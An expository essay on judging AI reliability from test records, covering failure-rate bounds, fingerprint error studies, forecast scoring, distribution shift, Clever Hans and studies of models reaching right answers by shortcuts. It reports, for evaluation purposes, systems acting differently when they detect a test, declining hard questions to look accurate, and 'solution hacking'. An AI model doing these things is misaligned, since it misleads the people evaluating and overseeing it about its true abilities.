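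Testers can also reduce the number of tests by assuming more about the failures. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, describe how a regulator might certify the vision system of a car's emergency brake to the standard of one failure in a billion hours. The tester makes many slightly altered copies of an image and records the network's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer for each. The tester then fits a normal (bell-shaped) curve to these values and uses its tail to estimate how often the wrong answer would outscore the right one. This takes far fewer trials than waiting for failures.

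The result then depends heavily on the curve. A probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, where a sample of practical size contains no data. Levy and Perl test whether the numbers follow a normal curve, but such a test mostly reflects the middle of the distribution. They also report that on small networks the method came within 1% of exact calculations. This supports an estimate of 5%, but it can't confirm an estimate of one in a billion.

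By 2011, faster computers had made much longer tests possible. Looking back at their paper, Littlewood and Strigini noted that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the software that runs and marks the tests can be trusted. If there is one chance in a thousand that this software would pass anything, more passed tests won't reduce that chance. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit of around one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. The level of reliability that testing can establish depends on the system and on how much evidence people have the resources to collect.

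### Judging fingerprint examiners by their results

Courts relied on fingerprint examiners for decades without good measurements of how often the examiners were wrong. An examiner compares a latent print, such as a smudged mark from a crime scene, with a print from a known person and judges whether the same finger made both. The judgment is partly subjective, and examiners can't fully specify how they make it.

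In 2011 the FBI and Noblis, a scientific nonprofit, published a large study of fingerprint examiners' decisions. The US Office of Justice Programs calls it a black-box study because it measured the accuracy of examiners' conclusions without considering how they reached them. The researchers gave each of 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744 pairs. Only the researchers knew which pairs matched. An examiner could declare a match, rule one out, or call the comparison inconclusive.

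The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons between prints from different people, and wrongly excluded a match in 7.5% of comparisons between prints from the same finger. False matches are the more dangerous error, and their rate is estimated from only six errors in about 4,000 comparisons. The 95% upper bound is about 0.3%, twice the observed rate.

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues then retested 72 of the examiners after about seven months, giving each 25 of the same pairs (*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, 2012). The examiners repeated 89.1% of their matches and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changed decisions became inconclusive. A newer study gave 156 examiners 100 pairs each, as To and Cuellar (2026) summarise in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*.

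Researchers disagree about how to count inconclusive decisions. *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (Kukucka, 2022) examines a study in which handwriting experts wrongly attributed two samples to the same writer in 114 of 3,713 decisions, or 3.1%. Excluding the inconclusive decisions raises the rate to 3.6%. The difference is small here, but it could be large for an examiner who avoids every hard case. An AI system that declines to answer hard questions can look more accurate in the same way, so an evaluator should report how often it declined as well as how often it was wrong.

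Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, accept that examiners can be very accurate but also object that the tests may not resemble real work. The prints were often clearer than those from crime scenes, and examiners knew that researchers were testing them, which may have made them more cautious. Computer searches of large databases also increasingly turn up very similar prints from different people, which are harder to tell apart. Across the studies they review, false match rates range from under 1% to more than 18%, depending on the conditions and materials.

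Quigley-McBride and Blackall also object that the examiners did not share a well-defined method. Most follow a standard sequence of steps, but it doesn't specify how many features must agree before an examiner declares a match. The study therefore measured a mixture of personal methods, and they argue that its error rates don't validate any one of them. Their argument limits what a court can infer about an examiner who wasn't in the study, though it doesn't undermine the average error rate for the examiners tested.

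An AI system avoids part of this problem because an evaluator can test the same system that people will use, whereas a court usually hears from an examiner whom nobody tested. But this advantage lasts only while the system stays the same. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after any material update. If the developers replace the archivist's system with a new version, her 50 correct dates came from the old one.

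### Scoring forecasts

Forecasts of future events, such as next month's election, make good tests because the answers can't leak beforehand. But most forecasts are probabilities, so an evaluator can't simply mark each one right or wrong.

One way to judge such forecasts is by their calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as predicted, so that, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Assessing calibration takes many forecasts, and good calibration isn't enough by itself. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

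The Brier score also rewards forecasts that distinguish one day from another. It is the average of

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The person who says "30%" every morning scores 0.21. Another forecaster, equally well calibrated, might say "80%" on some days and "10%" on the rest, and would score 0.11.

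ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses Brier scores to compare language models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. In October 2025 the institute reported that the superforecasters were ahead, with a score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model it had tested, after adjusting for question difficulty. It projected that models would match them in about November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Models have improved a great deal since those tests, so the 2025 scores don't show who is ahead now.

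A gap of 0.02 takes many questions to establish. If the difference between two forecasters' scores on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.15, the gap will be twice its standard error only after about 225 independent questions. Questions about the same election or the same share prices are not independent, so the real number would be higher. Selection is also a problem, since organisers choose superforecasters for their past success. Scoring them on new questions deals with this, because luck in old competitions doesn't help with new ones.

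### The cost of an error

The number of successes an evaluator needs depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose researching a date costs the archivist $500, and correcting a wrong date in an exhibition catalogue would cost $5,000. Relying on the system is cheaper than checking if its failure rate is below 500/5,000, or 10%. By the rule of three, 30 clean trials are enough to support this, so her 50 are more than she needs. In general, if checking an answer costs S and an error costs C, an evaluator needs about 3C/S clean trials.

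Using the upper bound as if it were the failure rate can backfire, even though it seems cautious. Winkler and colleagues describe Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. If we use the rule of three for the false positive rate, the probability that Casey has the disorder is only about 2%. Winkler and colleagues instead started with a prior based on expert advice and used the average of the updated distribution, which gave a probability of 5.3%. The rule of three made a false alarm look more likely, which could have led doctors to take the result less seriously. Winkler and colleagues recommend using the whole distribution in such decisions.

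When an error would harm other people, the evaluator should not be the only one to decide how many errors are acceptable. Levy and Perl want a public authority to set the acceptable failure rate before anyone tests the system. They compare this rate to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in return for faster travel. Setting the rate first also prevents a developer from running the test and then declaring whatever result it gave good enough.

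Sometimes people can't collect the required record and have to find a way to do without it. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from separate protection. The archivist would face a similar problem if one of her photographs became evidence in a land dispute worth $5 million. To justify relying on the system, she would need about 30,000 clean trials, which would cost $15 million at $500 each. Researching that one photograph would cost only $500.

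## To which new cases does a good record extend?

A neighbouring county hears about the archivist's 50 correct dates and wants to use the system on its own photographs. Her record may not help much, because she drew her sample from one collection. Every success rate is measured over some range of cases, and the same system can do much worse outside it.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out conditions under which a test score is a good estimate of future accuracy. Evaluators need enough fresh, independent test cases, drawn from the same population as the future cases. In their example, a good score on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures, supports the claim that a program will do well on further pictures of the same sort. To conclude that programs are getting better at classifying images in general, researchers must also assume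 that other image problems resemble ImageNet and that its categories capture what "image classification" means.

### When the mix of cases changes

Suppose that 95% of the photographs in a test are street scenes, which the system dates correctly 99.5% of the time. The other 5% are interiors, and it gets 70% of those right. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 0.995 + 0.05 × 0.70 ≈ 98%

Family historians then start sending in pictures of weddings and parlours, until interiors make up 40% of the work. The accuracy becomes

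0.60 × 0.995 + 0.40 × 0.70 ≈ 88%

The system is the same as before, but errors are now about six times as common.

An evaluator who knows both rates can predict this. If interiors make up a share r of the work, the accuracy is 0.995 − 0.295r, which drops below 95% once r passes about 15%. The overall figure of 98% isn't enough for this calculation. A random test of 300 photographs may not be enough either, because it would contain only about 15 interiors. Sampling each kind separately is better. Even then, the calculation assumes that the new interiors are about as hard to date as the old ones.

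Sometimes the cases themselves change. Grote and colleagues mention that as the Covid-19 virus mutated, many of its early symptoms lost their diagnostic value. A prediction can also alter what it predicts, as when an epidemic forecast affects when a government decides to end a lockdown. And a system may act differently when it can detect a test, so even realistic test cases may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

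### The generality problem

To decide how far to trust a single answer, an evaluator has to decide what kind of case it is. Reliabilists face the same difficulty, known as the generality problem. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) imagine Smith looking out of a window and seeing a maple tree. The process that forms her belief can be described as seeing, as relying on the shape of a leaf, or as identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, in this case a pane of glass. All three descriptions are true, but the last kind of process is usually unreliable, so a theory that bases justification on reliability gives different verdicts depending on which description we use.

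Conee and Feldman think a solution must choose the description by a general rule that gives sensible verdicts. Without such a rule, reliabilists can decide whether a belief seems justified and then pick a description to match. They compare this to explaining that a horse won because it was "the suitable type", when we identify the suitable type by seeing which horse wins. The rule also can't bring in another theory of justification under a new name, for instance by sorting beliefs by whether they are based on adequate evidence.

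Everyday categories don't provide such a rule. Smith can tell at a quick glance that there is a tree in the garden, but not how many leaves it has. Narrower categories help up to a point, but if we keep dividing them wherever the accuracy differs, we end up with one category that contains only successes and another that contains only failures. For example, someone who multiplies numbers by adding them gets 2 × 2 right, so the method "adding in order to multiply 2 by 2" never fails. Conee and Feldman judge the prospects of a solution to be "worse than bleak", and according to PhilArchive's guide to the topic, it is still undecided whether the answers philosophers have offered succeed.

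An evaluator can avoid part of the problem by naming a kind of case in advance and testing the system on it. But each photograph still belongs to many kinds. If the system is right about 99.5% of street scenes and 80% of pictures taken at night, neither rate clearly applies to a street at night. The archivist would do best to test the system on night-time streets, but she may own only a dozen such pictures, and even if the system got all of them right, its failure rate could plausibly be 20%.

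### Buses on their sides

The philosopher Buijsman raised a related question in 2023. Even if we agree on how to describe a process, which of its possible uses count towards its reliability? As Grote and colleagues summarise the answer, it is enough for the process to be reliable across cases similar to the present one.

Buijsman starts with a person who can't see a picture but believes it shows a dog because an image classifier labels it that way. If reliability is measured over every possible input, the classifier is extremely unreliable, because most possible arrangements of coloured dots look like television static and an ordinary classifier still assigns each of them to a category. Counting only realistic pictures doesn't solve the problem, because classifiers can fail on many of those too. Yet people do seem to get justified beliefs from classifiers they use on suitable pictures, so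 Buijsman concludes that the relevant range must be smaller.

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) provides the main evidence about realistic pictures. It tested Inception-v3, a well-known classifier of the time, using computer models of 30 objects found on roads, such as school buses and traffic lights. The classifier recognised 83% of the objects in ordinary views. When the researchers placed each object at random positions and angles, it was right only 3.09% of the time for the median object, hence the often-quoted figure that it got 97% of poses wrong. Turning an object by eight to ten degrees could be enough to cause a mistake.

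This figure also depends on the range of cases tested. The random poses included upside-down buses and buses far from the camera, so it doesn't mean the classifier would misread 97% of vehicles on a real road.

Later models do much better. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 networks and found that accuracy fell by an average of 29.5% on unusual poses, and by 14.5% for the best network. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, asked people and AI models to choose between two names for each object. On rotated objects, people were right 98.9% of the time and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7%. The best of five vision-only networks was right 70.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and the GPT-4 and Claude models in the study also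 did clearly worse on rotated objects than on upright ones. The researchers had chosen nearly half of the rotated pictures because another network had failed on them. On the rest, the best vision-only network reached 82%, so the choice of pictures explains only part of the gap.

Recognising a rotated object is also a different skill from judging the rotation itself. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) showed models two images and asked whether rotating the first would give the second. When the images were the same printed letter at different angles, GPT-5.2 said yes only 53% of the time. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) found that nine open-source models could usually tell whether an object had been rotated (84.2% on average) but were close to guessing about how far. Newer models may have improved on both tasks. But someone who saw only Gemini's 97.7% might easily have assumed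 that a model so good with rotated objects could also judge rotation well.

### Who judges which cases are similar?

Buijsman proposes two criteria for choosing the relevant cases. First, if a classifier reports a hammer, we should look at the cases where it reports a hammer or should have, so the hammers it misses count against it. Second, among these cases, we should look at pictures that differ from the present one only in plausible ways. This range of pictures must be reasonably large, and we can't choose it by looking at where the system succeeds. The system's success within the range must also not be accidental.

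Buijsman's proposal gives sensible results for some well-known failures. One study of programs that classify people's gender from their faces found an accuracy of about 99% for white men and as low as 65% for another group, a difference that a single average would hide. Under the proposal, a user could be justified in believing such a program about a white man's face but not about other faces.

The proposal depends on a measure of similarity. For loan applications, we could add up the differences in age, income and so on, dividing each by how much it usually varies. For pictures of an object, we could use the difference in camera angle. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) found that vision models typically performed worse as the viewpoint moved further from their reference views. But an evaluator who doesn't know what a system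 relies on can't be sure that such a measure includes the differences that affect its outputs.

The Go program KataGo, for example, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to look for its weaknesses, and this opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. Amateurs could beat the opponent, but it won against KataGo by steering it into unusual positions where KataGo failed to detect that a large ring of its own stones was about to be captured. Human experts learned the technique and used it to beat several top programs.

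In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of repairing the fault. Training KataGo on examples of the trick stopped the original opponent, but that opponent won again after slight retraining. Nine rounds of attack and defence had much the same result. A program with a different type of network was also vulnerable. Most of the new attacks were variants of the old one, with a ring of a different size or different stones inside it. To people, the variants looked almost the same and were no harder to defend against, but training the program on one variant didn't reliably protect it against the next.

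A human judge would have called these positions similar and expected a program that had mastered one to cope with the others. The example also shows how much an opponent can change the mix of cases, since someone looking for positions that almost never arise in normal play can bring them about in every game. KataGo's record against strong players was still good evidence of how it would do against other strong players.

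An evaluator with white-box access could judge two inputs similar when they produce similar internal activity in the network, but this shows only that the network treats them alike, which may be the mistake. A classifier that confuses an overturned bus with a snowplough may well have similar activity for both. So Buijsman's proposal is more useful for explaining what reliability means than for finding where a system is reliable.

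### Green emeralds and grue ones

Nelson Goodman described a more general form of this difficulty in the 1950s. Every emerald examined so far is green, so we expect the next one to be green too. Goodman called an emerald "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, any emerald first examined after that date will be blue.

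Tests of AI systems leave room for rival descriptions more ordinary than "grue". Suppose that none of the archivist's 50 photographs is later than 1950. Her results then fit "dates photographs correctly" and "dates photographs correctly up to 1950, and gives 1950 for anything later" equally well. If her whole collection ends in 1950, testing even 5,000 more photographs from it won't distinguish the two descriptions, but testing one photograph from 1975 would.

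Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies Goodman's point to a benchmark of legal questions that come with the texts needed to answer them. A high score could come from general legal reasoning, skill at answering questions about a supplied text, or familiarity with the questions' sources. How well we should expect the model to do when a lawyer asks it to find the current law by itself depends on which of these produced the score.

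Goodman's answer was that we should prefer words like "green" because people have used them successfully in many past predictions. This is less helpful with an opaque system. "Legal reasoning" has a good record as a description of people, since a person who passes a law exam can usually do other things that lawyers do, but that record may not carry over to a system that learned differently. Reynolds doesn't rely on a single rule for choosing between descriptions. Evaluators should state which new cases they expect the result to cover, then look for evidence about those cases, preferably by sampling them directly or by changing the features most likely to make a difference.

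Many benchmarks make it harder to judge which new cases a good record extends to, because it is unclear what they measure. A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the thing it claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed articles on 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". About 12% of the benchmarks took their questions only from material that was easy to obtain, and another 27% did so in part. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

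One of their examples is a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't show how well it would handle awkward ones. This matters a good deal for a claim about mathematical ability, but little for one about exam questions of that type.

The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also stopped at 2024 and left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences. A score with weak construct validity may still be a sound estimate of how a model will do on more questions of the same kind, even if we are wrong about which ability it reflects.

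### Two sound studies that do not fit together

Evaluators often try to draw conclusions about new cases by combining several results. Reynolds argues that two inferences can each be well supported even when the conclusion drawn from both is not.

Accurate studies of a model and of the human review of its output may not show that the reviewed work is sound. Suppose one study finds that a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the relevant texts. Another finds that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in research memos written by a product based on the model. The product also has to search for cases, and it might miss an important one in 20% of memos, leaving them seriously flawed even after review. The first study didn't test searching, and the lawyers in the second were not looking for missing cases.

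Combining the studies can give wrong predictions even when they cover the same systems, requests and errors. Suppose that system A makes serious errors in 10 of 100 drafts and system B in 50 of 100, and that lawyers catch 54 of the 60 errors, or 90%. If we apply that rate to both systems, we would expect one bad memo from A and five from B after review. But A's errors might be missing cases, of which lawyers catch only 5 of 10, while B's are invented citations, of which they catch 49 of 50. Then five bad memos from A remain after review and only one from B, even though A made fewer errors in its drafts. The average catch rate doesn't show this because it combines two kinds of error that lawyers catch at different rates.

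Something similar to the first failure has already happened with legal research tools. Their makers had advertised them as free of "hallucinations", or invented content, because they drew on trusted databases. A study by Magesh and colleagues, cited by Reynolds, found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

Reynolds then considers a hypothetical employment-law firm in Ontario that wants to use such a product to assess whether dismissal clauses are enforceable and how much notice dismissed employees should get. The firm tests the complete arrangement it plans to use, including the database and a lawyer's line-by-line review, on 200 requests of each kind from files it didn't use during development. Before anyone sees the memos, two lawyers list the cases each memo must mention. The firm repeats the test with irrelevant but similar-looking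 cases placed near the top of the search results.

The firm sets its standard in advance. It will accept a use if the 95% upper bound on the rate of seriously defective memos after review is below 3% and no memo cites a source that can't be found. It will reject the use if the lower bound is above 3% or any such citation remains. Reynolds made up these results to show how the verdicts can differ:

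| Request | Search results | Defective memos after review | 95% bound on the rate | Untraceable citations remaining | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal clause | Ordinary | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Dismissal clause | Irrelevant cases added | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Length of notice | Ordinary | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | 2 | Rejected |
| Length of notice | Irrelevant cases added | 24 of 200 | At least 8.41% | 3 | Rejected |

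The firm has good reason to use the product for only one of these kinds of request, and only with ordinary search results, even though a lawyer might call them all "employment law research". The firm also has no record of how the product performs with the next version of the model or the database.

This reasoning doesn't use the developer's benchmark score. The firm's test can't confirm that the score predicts good memos, because it covers only one system and therefore only one score. To find out whether higher scores go with fewer defects, someone would have to try several systems on the same requests. Until then, the score may help the firm choose which products to test, but its own 400 requests are much better evidence for its decision.

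Testing the intended use directly takes more work than reading a score, and Reynolds accepts that a firm with less at stake could make do with a smaller check of old files and a trial period. An evaluator may also rescue a failed claim by narrowing it. After seeing the results, the firm could look through the 182 notice requests that went well, find that most concerned managers, and announce that the product is reliable for managers. It would need a fresh set of managers' requests to test that claim.

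## What does a correct answer show about the method behind it?

The law firm in Reynolds's example could decide whether to use its research product without knowing how the product finds cases. Some evaluators need to know more. A teacher who sets an algebra problem usually knows the answer already and wants to find out whether the pupil can do algebra. Similarly, people often take a system's score on a mathematics test as evidence that the system can reason.

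A correct answer is evidence for one method over another only if the two methods predict different results. Suppose the teacher gives an AI system equations from a textbook. The system might derive each solution by algebra, or it might try small whole numbers until one fits. Textbook authors like tidy solutions, so let us say that both methods succeed on 95% of the problems. Bayes's rule gives the effect of each result on the odds that the system is deriving its answers:

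new odds = old odds × P(result | derivation) / P(result | shortcut)

If the teacher starts with odds of 1:9, each correct answer multiplies them by 0.95/0.95, which is 1, so they are still 1:9 after a thousand correct answers.

She then alters the equations so that most solutions are large numbers or fractions. Algebra still works 95% of the time, but trying small whole numbers now works only 30% of the time. Five correct answers in a row multiply the odds by

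(0.95/0.30)^5 ≈ 318

which turns 1:9 into about 35:1, or a 97% probability of derivation. Errors on the altered equations matter even more, since each one divides the odds by 14 (0.70/0.05). With four correct answers and one error, the odds would be slightly worse than even.

This calculation treats the results as independent and allows for only two methods. The system might instead use a third, a memorised formula that works for any numbers but only in equations of this one form. If a ninth of the teacher's initial doubt concerned this third method, five correct answers would raise the probability of derivation only to about 49%, and further equations of the same form could never raise it above 50%. She would have to vary the form of the equations as well as the numbers. Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines a choice between hypotheses when it fits them equally well. The teacher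 can remove the underdetermination here only if she thinks of the rival method and finds a problem on which it would do worse.

### The horse that could not count

In 1904 a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed able to read, do arithmetic and name musical notes, tapping out his answers with a hoof. According to Skeptical Inquirer (2013), believers and sceptics argued until it became clear that only experiments could settle the matter, and a scientific commission assigned the experiments to the psychologist Oskar Pfungst.

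In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes testing the horse with questioners who knew the answer and with questioners who didn't. If Hans worked out his answers, this should have made no difference, but if he was somehow getting them from the questioner, he should have failed whenever the questioner didn't know. For the sums, Hans's owner, Mr von Osten, whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. They then repeated each sum when they both knew the two numbers.

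| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% correct in 42 tests | 8% correct in 49 tests |
| Picking out a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Pfungst mixed tests in which the questioner knew the answer with tests in which he didn't, so tiredness or a bad mood can't easily explain the difference in Hans's accuracy. In one series, Hans tapped 14 for a card marked 8 that nobody could see, then tapped 8 once von Osten knew what was on the card.

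These results showed that Hans depended on the questioner, but not how. Von Osten thought that Hans's hearing was so sharp that the horse could hear a question spoken only inwardly. Pfungst found that Hans did just as well when Pfungst did not put the question even inwardly. He then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner and in only two of the 35 in which he certainly couldn't. In the other 11, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans wore the blinders throughout, so their discomfort did not cause the failures.

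An earlier attempt with smaller blinders shows how easily this test could have gone wrong. Hans kept straining to see around them, and in 39 of 108 tests Pfungst couldn't tell whether the horse had seen the questioner. Von Osten counted these as tests in which Hans saw nothing. By that count, Hans was right about 53% of the time without seeing the questioner, which would suggest that he didn't need to see him.

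Pfungst eventually found the signal by watching von Osten closely. A questioner would lean forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans would start tapping. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head would jerk up very slightly, and Hans would stop. The questioners did this without realising it. Pfungst confirmed the explanation by giving the signals on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent over until the fourteenth tap, and Hans kept tapping until then, although a horse that could add would have stopped at 7.

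Still, Hans nearly always tapped the right number when the questioner knew the answer and stood within about three and a half metres. This was no help to anyone who wanted to learn something the questioner didn't know. Hans did have a real ability to react, in about a third of a second, to movements that most onlookers never noticed. The spectators were right to think that some ability explained his success, but they were mistaken about which ability it was.

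### A machine with every conversation on tape

Pfungst could test the rival explanations because he found conditions in which they predicted different answers. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an imaginary machine that no conversation could expose. A large team of programmers lists every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next line. After the person answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. If the list is complete, the machine replies sensibly to anything.

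Block thinks that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. He is arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. The machine has this capacity, so if it isn't intelligent, the view is false, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. Block still accepts that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours.

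He supports the argument with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, taking white against one and black against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the two are really playing each other. His play is no evidence that he is any good at chess, though a spectator might think him a genius. In this case, an evaluator could test Jones's ability by making him play one grandmaster at a time.

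The obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. Block estimates that an hour's conversation needs about 100 sentences and that there are perhaps 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words. That makes 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. That is fair, but it does not help someone who suspects an actual system of looking up its answers. There are roughly 10^20 ways to pair two ten-digit numbers. A system with room for 10^13 stored answers could hold at most one in ten million of the products, so if it multiplies randomly chosen pairs correctly, it must be calculating most of them. An evaluator can conclude this from the system's size and its answers, but cannot tell from them which procedure it uses.

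A later article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that Block's conclusion doesn't follow, because his machine is unintelligent due to the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Neither side of this dispute gives us a reason to doubt the machine's replies, which are sensible by design. An evaluator who wants only an hour of sensible conversation can therefore credit the machine with reliability, but the list gives no reason to expect sensible replies after that hour.

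### Right answers without a sound solution

Current language models don't store whole conversations in a table, but they do sometimes reach right answers in ways that a test's designers did not intend. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, call this "solution hacking". By their definition, a solution is a hack if its final answer is correct but, at an essential step, a shortcut replaces the reasoning that the problem was meant to test. An unusual method is not a hack if experts would accept it as a legitimate way of using that reasoning. A judge has to consider three questions:

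- Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem was designed to test, and not some minor detail?
- Does it avoid the intended kind of reasoning, or is it another legitimate way of doing it?
- Does the solution establish the answer, or does it show only that the answer fits some of the facts given?

One of their examples is a chemistry problem that asks which thallium salt is 81% metal by mass. The model recalls thallium sulphate, finds that its metal content matches, and stops. It never calculates the metal content of the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so its solution does not rule them out. In a similar problem about another salt, a different solution first derives an equation from the data, then tries iron, checks it against all the facts given, and uses the equation to exclude the other candidates. Both solutions test a candidate, but only the second shows that its answer must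 be right.

To find out how common this is, Ren and colleagues collected 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry from three leading models, deliberately including many that an AI judge had flagged as suspicious. Experts with PhDs in the relevant subject labelled the solutions without seeing the judge's verdicts, and classed 35.2% as hacks. Only one expert labelled each solution, so the study doesn't measure how often two experts would agree. The experts marked some cases as borderline.

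Ren and colleagues used these labels to build a better judge, in which three AI models vote but no model votes on its own solutions. They applied it to 603 solutions to easy problems and to 3,528 solutions that eleven models gave to harder ones. The judge flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems, and 37.4% of solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult collection written by experts. Despite the definition, these percentages include solutions with wrong final answers. For an evaluator interpreting a score, the share of correct answers that the judge flagged is more useful. On the harder problems, GPT-4.1 had the highest share, at 44.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest, at 8.2%.

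| Model | Correct answers | Share of these flagged | Correct and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 gave the most correct answers of the eleven models, but it drops to third place if the flagged ones don't count.

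All these figures depend on a judge with limited accuracy. It agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the 300 solutions, but a judge that called every solution sound would have agreed with them on 64.8%. It found 61% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that the true shares are higher than the reported ones. This has some support, since using the experts' labels to correct an earlier version of the judge raised the estimates in all three subjects. But where hacks are rare, false alarms can outnumber misses. If 10% of a model's solutions were hacks and the judge made errors at the same rates, it would flag about 21% of the model's solutions.

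The rules also made some models' solutions harder to flag. Most models' solutions were flagged if two of three judges agreed, but for the three models that served as judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, only two judges could vote and both had to agree. This rule may partly explain Gemini's low figure. Comparisons between versions of one company's model are safer, because Ren and colleagues used a single outside judge for each company. In those comparisons, most newer versions had fewer hacks, though the rate for Claude Opus rose from 20.4% in version 4.7 to 35.2% in version 4.8.

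Earlier studies with human graders found the same kind of problem. In *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025), former olympiad medallists and researchers graded AI models' solutions to problems proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad. On problems with a definite final answer, five models gave the right one in 31% to 63% of cases, but at most 14% of those right answers came with a fully correct solution. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these percentages are out of date, but they show how large the gap between correct answers and correct solutions can be.

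A correct answer is weaker evidence of a sound method when a model gets many attempts and needs only one success. A model that guesses with a 10% chance of being right each time has an 88% chance of at least one right answer in 20 independent attempts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* that scores requiring only one success were especially vulnerable to right answers with flawed reasoning, and that sampling more solutions and choosing among them did not fix the problem.

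### Is a numerical search invalid?

One of the solutions that Ren and colleagues classify as a hack seems to deserve more credit. The problem is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model reasons that primes so close together must all lie near the number's sixth root, which is about 200,162. It tests the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, then multiplies runs of six primes until one gives the right product. Ren and colleagues object that this search replaces the intended number-theoretic derivation and shows only that the candidate primes multiply to the given number.

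But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so if six consecutive primes multiply to the given number, they are the only answer. Multiplying them is as conclusive a check as multiplying Cole's two factors. Ren and colleagues themselves accept testing candidates where it is a recognised method and the check is conclusive. A sensible person with a calculator might also take the sixth root and search nearby.

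In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define reasoning as a kind of search in which a system looks for a chain of intermediate steps from question to answer, chooses each step based on the last, and stops when it reaches its goal. They agree with Ren and colleagues that correct answers alone are a poor measure of reasoning, but the search for the six primes fits their definition fairly well.

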